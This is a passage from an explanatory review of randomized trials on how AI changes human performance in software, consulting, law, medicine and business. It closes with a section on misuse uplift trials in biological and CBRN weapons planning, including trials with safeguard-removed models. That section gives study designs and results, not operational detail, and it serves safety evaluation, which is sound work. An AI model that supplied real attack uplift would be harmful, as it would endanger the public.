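METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration", and in the same passage calls the trial method "now unreliable". The first claim is stronger than the intervals support. It rests partly on the likely direction of the biases and partly on what participants told METR. The first trial had shown that such impressions can be far from the measured time.

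### Replacement designs

METR has proposed six ways to continue. Each avoids some of the trouble with missing tasks and developers, but has drawbacks of its own.

| Design | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | More people comply | Higher cost per hour, and less like ordinary work |
| The same fixed task for everyone | Developers can't hold back tasks | Not the developers' own work |
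| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Less selection of tasks | More refusals and lower statistical power |
| Observational data, such as records of agent sessions | Nobody has to give up AI | No control group |
| Questionnaires | Cheap and broad | People misjudge their own speed |
| Evaluations of agents working alone | No participants needed | No direct measure of what people gain |

METR has published results from at least two of these, neither of which involves random assignment. A week before the proposals came out, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own staff. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same successful work, and the researcher divided this by the time the person had been active. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 to 13. The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once,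 more than two on average.

These ratios are best read as rough upper limits. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample from one staff member, such jobs made up about 47% of the estimated time the work would have taken without AI. The research institute Epoch AI treats its own estimate for engineers on OpenAI's Codex project as an upper bound for the same reason. The language model's estimates were also usually higher than people's own in the 34 cases where METR could compare them.

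METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. It asked about speed and value separately, because a task done faster may not have been worth doing. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

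METR could rarely check respondents' answers against their work. It looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two had public work it could inspect, and both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any subgroup. Respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in a different group of developers.

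One of METR's ideas for a future survey is to reintroduce randomization. Researchers would ask people how much money they would accept to give up AI tools for a month, and then, with some probability, actually take the tools away. This could also provide a small control group, though perhaps an expensive one. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep access for a month, though METR considers this figure weak evidence.

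## Trials with consultants, writers, lawyers and other professionals

The developers in METR's trial could not tell that AI was slowing them down. Consultants, writers and lawyers face a related difficulty, because a model may do one task well and fail at another that looks just as hard. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) calls this uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do the "jagged frontier", and reports the experiment that is the standard evidence for it.

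### Two consulting projects

The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. They first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts, and each consultant did one of two projects.

For the project inside the frontier, 385 consultants developed a new shoe for a neglected market. The project had 18 tasks, from brainstorming ideas to writing a press release. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than the control group and worked 25.1% faster, and graders scored their work more than 40% higher.

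The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a clothing company's three brands it should invest in, using a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from interviews with managers. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the correct answer depended on details in the notes. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants chose the right brand. About 70% did so with GPT-4, and about 60% with GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. Taken together, the two AI groups were correct 19 percentage points less often than the group without AI.

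If the three groups were about equal in size, the 95% interval for that drop is roughly 10 to 28 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 10-point gap between the two AI groups is only about 1.7 standard errors, too little to conclude that the introduction made things worse. The consultants were free to ignore GPT-4's answer, so many of them presumably didn't notice that it was wrong.

The researchers had looked for a task on which GPT-4 would fail and skilled people would succeed, and they report that it was hard to find one because the model was so capable. The trial therefore shows that such tasks existed in 2023 and could mislead professionals, but not how common they were. The 19-point figure isn't enough to decide whether a consultant should use AI, because that also depends on how often such tasks come up. A consultant who meets one a year should probably use AI, while one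 who meets them every week might do better without it.

The 18 parts of the shoe project all belong to one assignment, so the trial in effect compared only two projects. These differed both in what GPT-4 could do and in how the researchers scored them. The shoe project had no right answer, so graders judged its quality. On the brand project, graders also rated AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when the recommendations were wrong, so if the researchers had measured only quality, this project would have looked like another success for AI.

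### Weaker and stronger professionals

On the shoe project, consultants who had scored below average on the baseline task improved on their baseline scores by 43% when they used GPT-4, and the others improved by 17%. Part of that difference could be regression to the mean, since some people score low because they had a bad hour and tend to do better next time with or without AI.

*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) also found that AI narrowed the gap between workers. Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, paid them for good work, and gave a random half access to ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, average time fell by 40% and quality rose by 18%. Participants who had been given ChatGPT were twice as likely to report using it in their real jobs two weeks later, according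 to the abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023).

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, a pre-registered experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, tested whether AI could make up for a missing colleague. The journal version covers 791 professionals from research and development or the commercial side, who spent a working day on real product problems from their own business units. They were randomly assigned to work alone or with someone from the other side, and with or without AI. Individuals with AI produced proposals about as good as those of pairs without it. According to Orrell, in *The Surprising Benefits of 'Cooperative' AI*, the working paper put the gain for individuals at 0.37 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the control group to about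 its 64th percentile.

Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups wrote more balanced proposals. The researchers assessed the quality of the ideas separately from people's choices among them. The benefit seemed to come mainly from better ideas, and AI did little to improve the choices. Evaluators judged the proposals on paper, so the trial can't show whether the ideas would have sold.

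### An average that hides gains and losses

An average effect can be close to zero even if AI makes a large difference to everyone. Suppose that half of the 40 data analysts in the earlier example are experienced, with equal numbers in each group. The assistant saves an experienced analyst 20 minutes. It costs an inexperienced one 16 minutes, because they follow its bad suggestions. The average saving is

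$$\frac{20 - 16}{2} = 2 \text{ minutes},$$

with a standard error of 9.5 minutes, so the company would see no clear effect. Statisticians call effects that differ between people in this way heterogeneous.

The company could analyze the two kinds of analyst separately, but each comparison would have only 10 people in each group. The standard error rises to 13.4 minutes, and both intervals include zero. The difference between the two effects is 36 minutes with a standard error of 19, so its interval runs from −1 to 73 minutes. To measure this difference as precisely as the overall average, the company would need four times as many analysts. It should also pre-register the split.

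*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) found such a pattern among 640 small-business owners in Kenya. The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements and surveyed them three times before randomization. The median owner was 26 and had run the business for a year. The 322 owners in the AI group could ask a GPT-4 assistant for business advice through WhatsApp, and the other 318 received a standard business guide. People rarely read such guides, but receiving one gave the control group a reason to report good news similar to the AI group's.

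The researchers asked about revenue and profit in four more surveys in the autumn of 2023 and combined the answers into one index. Before giving out the assistant, they had registered a plan to compare businesses that started below the median with those that started above it.

| Businesses | Effect of AI access (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 |
| Below the median at the start | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
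| Above the median at the start | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Difference between the halves | 0.27 | 0.06 to 0.48 |

The effects of −0.09 for the weaker businesses and +0.19 for the stronger ones average to 0.05, the overall effect. The loss is nearly 10% of profits or revenue, and the gain is about 15%. The loss is better established than the gain, whose interval includes zero. The registered plan also included splits by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT. After correcting for all three tests, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.03 for the difference by starting performance. They found no clear difference by gender or earlier use of ChatGPT.

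Their explanation of the difference changed between versions. In the February 2024 working paper, they thought the weaker owners had asked for help with harder problems. The version later published in *Management Science*, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, attributes the difference to which advice owners followed, because neither the questions nor the answers seemed to differ enough to explain it. As an illustration, the researchers contrast cutting prices, a generic suggestion that might lose money, with renting out new gaming accessories, which might make money. Owners chose what to ask and which suggestions to follow, so the evidence for either explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effects.

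This could be why AI helped weaker writers and hurt weaker business owners. A writer can hand in much of what ChatGPT produces, but an owner has to choose among suggestions and carry one out with limited money. The trials also differed in country, outcome and length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Copilot in ordinary office work

The largest of these trials, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), assigned participants no task. It covered 7,137 workers at 66 large firms between September 2023 and October 2024. A random half received Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into email, documents and video meetings. The firms were supposed to keep the groups unchanged for six months.

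Being assigned Copilot reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. For people who became regular users because of the assignment, using Copilot in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31% of the 11.7 hours a week an average worker had spent before. As in the Copilot trials with developers, this estimate comes from dividing the effect of assignment by the increase it caused in the share of regular users, which works out to about 36 percentage points.

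The division is less convincing here. It assumes that Copilot saved no time on email for people who used it less often, yet the median worker in the treatment group used it in 39% of the weeks. If occasional use also saved some time, the estimate of 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.3-hour figure doesn't depend on this assumption.

Regular users also gathered their email into fewer blocks, which gave them about four more hours of uninterrupted time a week. There was weaker evidence that they finished documents 5 to 25% sooner. Time in meetings did not change, although people used Copilot most in meetings. Dillon and colleagues think this is because workers can change how they handle email on their own, but can't shorten a meeting without coordinating with others. Because the median participant had only one close colleague with Copilot, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion study,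 describes these patterns as only a beginning. But Dillon and colleagues saw few differences for workers who had more colleagues with access, so larger changes may need a decision by the firm.

Use of the tool varied widely between firms. Workers in the treatment group used it in 6.3% of weeks at one firm and 75% at another. A worker's firm explained 25.6% of the variation in use, while earlier habits with email, meetings and documents explained 11.8%. Training or management could account for the differences between firms, but the researchers had no data on either.

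Microsoft sells Copilot and employs three of the study's four authors. The data are logs of activity in Microsoft's software, without the content, so they show when someone closed an email but not whether the reply was good. Workers did not write significantly more documents, so how they used the time they saved is mostly unknown.

### Law students and newer models

Law offers the best chance to see whether results changed as models improved, because overlapping teams ran several trials with students on realistic legal assignments. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. The graders did not know who had used AI.

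Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, then tested two newer tools. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and the other was Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), 127 students completed six assignments using one tool, the other, or neither. Both tools improved quality on four assignments. Productivity rose on five, with significant gains of 50% to 130%.

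Students using o1-preview produced deeper analysis, while Vincent AI did not increase the number of hallucinations, such as citations of cases that don't exist. OpenAI and the company behind Vincent AI gave the students free access to the tools but did not fund the study.

The researchers call the improvement in quality a marked contrast with GPT-4. The two trials had different students and assignments, but better models are still the most likely reason for the contrast, since GPT-4 had already improved speed but had not improved quality as much.

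A later trial with about 100 students supports the same conclusion. Four University of Minnesota professors posted the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, in April 2026, according to a review on the website Midwest Frontier AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60% and that recent tools produced better work than earlier ones. The professors had expected less encouraging results. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, students who used AI early in the exercise did better later without it, but using AI to revise finished analysis carried risks. The study could not have tested models released after it was posted.

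The consultant trial appeared in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026, two and a half years after the working paper, as Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute noted in *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*. Nobody seems to have repeated its brand project with professionals and a 2026 model. A current model would very probably find the right brand, because combining a spreadsheet with a few pages of notes is now easy. But a new trial could show a benefit of at most 15.5 percentage points, since 84.5% of the consultants got the answer right without AI.

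It is harder to guess whether the Kenyan result would change. A better model might give less bad advice, so owners who choose poorly would lose less. But it would still have only the information they typed into WhatsApp, and they would still have to decide which suggestion to spend their money on.

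## Medical trials that test the model alone and people using it

In the Kenyan business trial, nobody could say for certain which advice was right, so it was hard to tell whether the advice was bad or participants had chosen badly among good suggestions. This is easier in medicine, because doctors can agree on the answer to a written case before anyone else sees it. Researchers can then give the same case to a model alone, to people without the model and to people with it.

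### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs alone with people using them, in a trial of 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario might have. Participants read a scenario as if the symptoms were their own, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Their answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

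The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times those of people using a model (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). A success rate of 34.5% corresponds to odds of $0.345/0.655 \approx 0.53$, so the control group's odds were at most about $0.53 \times 1.76 \approx 0.93$, or a success rate of about 48%.

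The models were much weaker at choosing a course of action. Alone, they were right 56.3% of the time. People using them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, not significantly different from the control group's rate. Most participants chose wrongly with or without a model, and they tended to underestimate how urgent the symptoms were.

Participants imagined being ill and received £2.25 each, so they may have tried less hard than a worried patient would. That could explain low scores overall, but not why people with a chatbot did worse than people with a search engine. The scenarios also described common conditions, which many people can look up successfully. A chatbot might compare better with a search engine on rarer ones.

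### What users left out and what they kept

The transcripts show that correct answers were lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66 to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, which is about 26 percentage points below their average when given the scenario directly. The share fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

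The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. Several users mostly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed the model's likely answers.

The models also made mistakes that better-informed users could not have prevented. In two conversations, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user gave more details. In another, a model recommended part of a US phone number and then the Australian emergency number. Small differences in wording could also change the advice completely. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. The New York Times' *Health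 advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) reprints the message from one of them, who wrote that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that user to go to the emergency room and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Users often didn't pick the right condition even when a model mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant, when asked to justify their choice, said "the AI seemed pretty confident".

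The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat. It doesn't penalize wrong conditions, so a model that lists several has more chances of a match than a person who lists one or two. But this can't explain the whole gap, since the models' suggestions during the conversations also contained a correct condition about twice as often as the participants' answers did.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

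Bean and colleagues also checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results, using 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is made from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the passing mark for humans, but their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several scenarios, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

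For the second test, the researchers replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge and consult one of the three models. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. The simulation reproduced some of the drop from 94.9%, but it still greatly overstated how useful the chatbots were to people.

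The simulated patients also failed to show which scenarios people would find difficult. If simulated and human scores rose together one for one, a regression of one on the other would have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action, and zero or slightly negative for the conditions. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only ten scenarios. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten of them chose the right course of action or none did.

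### Physicians with GPT-4

Physicians should be better than laypeople at recognizing which symptoms matter. The best-known trial with physicians is older and smaller. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of the physicians could use their normal reference sources, and one randomly assigned group also had GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

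Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% interval −4 to 8), so a large benefit is unlikely but a modest one remains possible. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% and scored an estimated 16 points higher than physicians without AI. The interval for that difference was wide (2 to 30 points) because the researchers ran GPT-4 on the cases only three times.

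GPT-4 "alone" also had human help, because the researchers had refined its prompt over several attempts and gave it each complete case. The 25 physicians in the GPT-4 group had to write their own prompts, and nine of them had used such a model once or never. Unfamiliarity or a tendency to dismiss suggestions that contradicted a first impression might explain the result, but the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

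### Training, a new interface and a newer model

Several later trials found clear benefits. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) changed how 70 physicians worked with GPT-4, using the same kind of cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. The physicians pasted the whole case into a customized version, so they could not leave anything out. One group consulted it from the start and scored 85%. The other group answered first, then saw a comparison of their answer with the AI's that criticized both. Their score rose from 75% before the comparison to 82% after it.

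The researchers used that 75% as the baseline for both groups, so there was no separate control group without AI. Physicians who know help is coming may put less effort into a first answer, and a second look might improve it even without AI. However, Goh's control group scored almost exactly the same, which suggests the baseline wasn't artificially low.

In Pakistan, researchers trained physicians to use language models, then randomly assigned them to GPT-4o or conventional resources. According to LUMS, the researchers' university in Lahore, the 58 physicians scored 71% on average with GPT-4o and 43% without it. Because both groups were trained, the trial shows that GPT-4o helped trained physicians, but not whether the training contributed. These physicians may also have had more room to improve than Goh's, who scored much higher without AI.

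A trial with a newer model best shows what physicians do with correct advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) recruited 97 clinicians, mostly kidney specialists in France, for *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for clinicians without AI. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

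When GPT-5 suggested the right answer after a clinician's first answer was wrong, the clinician corrected it in only 85 of 178 cases (48%). Clinicians were much better at resisting bad advice, since only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. A stronger model didn't remove the problem, although the gain over working without AI was large. The control group had no other reference sources, which probably made the gain larger than it would be in a hospital.

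The AI group's first answers were right 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the control group. Chance may have contributed to the gap, but people may also work less carefully when they expect a suggestion. Comparing the AI group's answers before and after the suggestion would have put the benefit at 32 percentage points, instead of the 20 found by comparison with the control group.

| Participants and model | Measure | Model alone | People without it | People with it |
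|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK public, three models | Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | At most about 48% | Under 34.5% |
| UK public, three models | Chose the right action | 56.3% | Not significantly different from people with a model | Under 44.2% |
| US physicians, GPT-4 | Median reasoning score | 92% | 74% | 76% |
| US physicians, customized GPT-4 | Average reasoning score | 87% (90% in the abstract) | 75% (first answers) | 82 to 85% |
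| Mostly French kidney specialists, GPT-5 | Right diagnosis in top three | 77.1% | 37.2% | 57.5% |

Goh's physicians gained 2 of the 18 points that separated unaided physicians from GPT-4, or about 11%. The kidney specialists gained about half of a possible 40 points, and Everett's physicians gained more than half of a possible 12. The trials differed in their participants, interface, model and control condition, so they can't show which difference mattered most. But the larger gains in the other two trials show that Goh's result wasn't a general limit on what physicians can gain.

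### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

A person using a chatbot can reach a wrong diagnosis because the model lacks the knowledge to identify the right one. Even if the model has that knowledge, the person may omit a symptom or ignore a correct suggestion. A benchmark of written cases can detect only the missing knowledge, because nobody has to describe the symptoms or decide what to do with the answer. For example, two chatbots could get the same score on a written case of sudden headache even if only one of them would respond to a real patient with a question about a stiff neck.

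*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls part of this problem the "preformulation gap". Benchmark cases are already organized, but patients start with a worry and an incomplete story. In practice, a doctor's interview turns this into something like a benchmark case.

Both problems appear in the trial with the UK public. When people failed to name a condition, the model almost always had the necessary knowledge. But the models alone chose the wrong course of action in 44% of cases, and perfect communication would not have corrected those errors. Newer models are probably better on both counts, and they may ask better questions. The kidney trial suggests some correct advice would still go unused.

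### Sixteen clinics in Kenya

Written cases leave out much of what happens in a clinic, and trials with real patients are rare. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine that found only 19 randomized trials among the studies with real-world data.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and do much of the work of doctors, to use the electronic record system with or without an AI assistant. The assistant automatically checked their notes and raised alerts. Randomizing patients instead would have made each clinician work both with and without the AI, and habits learned with it could have carried over to patients seen without it.

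The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. In absolute terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

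Reviewers rated the AI group's notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans, as clearly better. But the groups did not clearly differ in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure.

Part of the reason may be that clinicians often didn't fully follow the model's advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel considered the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it justified in 28.4% of cases. The trial didn't test the model alone, so nobody knows how many treatment failures closer adherence would have prevented.

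Following the AI's advice more often would not always be good, either. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier non-randomized review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics, found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them. Clinicians left 62% of all the records unchanged after seeing the AI's advice, but 67 of the harmful recommendations still ended up in the final notes.

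Hospitalizations and deaths would be more convincing outcomes than expert judgements of treatment failure, but only 31 patients in Agweyu and colleagues' main analysis were hospitalized or died. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial.

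## Misuse uplift trials in biology and cybersecurity

Misuse uplift trials measure whether AI helps people with tasks that stand in for causing serious harm. Researchers use these tasks because no participant may carry out an attack. They therefore cannot observe the outcome that worries them, whereas the researchers in the Kenyan clinics could check on patients after two weeks. Participants write an attack plan in some trials and answer expert-level questions in others. The trials closest to a real attack take place in a laboratory, where participants try out relevant skills on low-risk material.

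### Attack plans judged by experts

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports one of the earliest of these trials, run by RAND. Teams played attackers and planned a biological attack, using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. According to a later review, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), there were 15 teams, the models dated from the summer of 2023, and the two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). Because RAND randomized teams rather than individuals, the trial compared only 15 results and could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

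OpenAI's January 2024 trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, had 100 participants, half of them biologists with PhDs and half students. Participants with GPT-4 gave more accurate answers than those with only the internet, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant.

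Anthropic has run several trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic ran the best known of these trials before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), each group had 8 to 10 people, hired through two contractors, and the consultancy Deloitte graded their plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it covered. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, call the uplift notable and cite it as one reason Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to the model.

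With nine people in each group, the 95% interval extends about 0.9 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so only a very large effect would be distinguishable from chance. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* and use this trial as an example of a valuable test that outsiders can learn less from if they cannot scrutinize its methods. A better plan may also still be unworkable. After an earlier trial, Anthropic reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

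Gupta and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon at the time, ran a much larger exercise, with 527 participants, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Participants in the first three domains had taken at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the field. Everyone received a one-page profile of a fictional attacker. In each domain, one group planned with an unreleased Amazon model, another used a search engine, and a third used a search engine on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Each plan's scores were based on four to six ratings by experts who did not know whether the participant had used the model.

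The researchers had decided beforehand to count uplift as "material" only if the model produced a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the scale on at least one score, in both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four domains. Amazon then trained the model not to repeat the kinds of help it had given and updated its content filter. When the researchers tested the new version, it stayed below the threshold.

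No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement in revised plans could have come from a second day of work. That would make uplift easier to find, but the researchers still found none in biology. However, a rule that requires two significant comparisons will miss some moderate effects.

The results for chemical plans follow the same pattern as the medical trials. Experts rated the model's instructions as equal to an expert's in 69% of cases, but participants' plans showed no material uplift.

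A larger sample also can't show whether experts judge plans accurately, because nobody carries the plans out. An expert's estimate that a plan has a 7% chance of success remains an untested opinion.

### Expert-level questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments could solve problems written for specialists. They used eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. Some were multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, and others involved hours of programming. Participants in the AI condition could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.

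Ten participants without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The order was fixed, so this part was not strictly randomized. Another 47 people with technical training did the programming and longer problem-solving tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition.

The summary of the study says that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The number is an odds ratio. Without AI, novices were right about 5% of the time, which corresponds to odds of $0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$. Multiplying by 4.16 gives

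$$0.053 \times 4.16 \approx 0.22, \qquad \frac{0.22}{1 + 0.22} \approx 18\%,$$

close to the "over 17%" that Zhang and colleagues report. Novices with AI were therefore right about three and a half times as often, which is still a large improvement, but they were wrong on most questions.

Novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, experts 22.2%, and novices without AI 5.1%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI and colleagues. Experts with AI might have scored higher still.

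Models working alone often outscored the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. More than 80% of the participants with AI tried to check its answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. On these tasks, people who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

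Epoch AI has argued that AI companies' tests of biological risk leave out the physical obstacles that make sceptics doubt an amateur could build a weapon, and that answering the sceptics probably requires trials in which participants do physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial, run by the research nonprofit Active Site.

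The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. All received four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to the laboratory for four hours each weekday. They worked alone on five tasks and had to find out for themselves how to do them.

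The main outcome was success at three core tasks that together represent the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Staff who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) succeeded at all three tasks. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected, so the trial had little power to detect a difference.

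Active Site gives the success rates for the separate tasks in its own summary:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

If success at each of the three core tasks were independent of success at the others, about 1 to 2% of each group would have finished all three (for the internet group, $0.55 \times 0.18 \times 0.12 \approx 1.2\%$). The actual rates were several times higher, probably because the same few capable people succeeded repeatedly. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on how many of those people were randomly assigned to each group.

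The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group succeeded more often and finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates had a p-value of 0.059 on a one-sided test, which counts only evidence in AI's favour. A two-sided test would roughly double that. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant (80% with AI and 63% without, p = 0.025). But participants partly chose how often to attend, so this comparison is not fully randomized.

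Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, an analysis they added after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%, and AI is unlikely to multiply the chance of success by much more than 2.5.

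The researchers also measured how far people got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because a person who gets stuck early also misses every later step of that task. A statistical model of how far each person progressed gave a probability of 81% to 96% that AI helped, depending on the task. AI seems to have helped novices at least a little in starting the work and getting further into it, though the trial didn't show that more of them finished.

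### Why written and physical tasks gave different results

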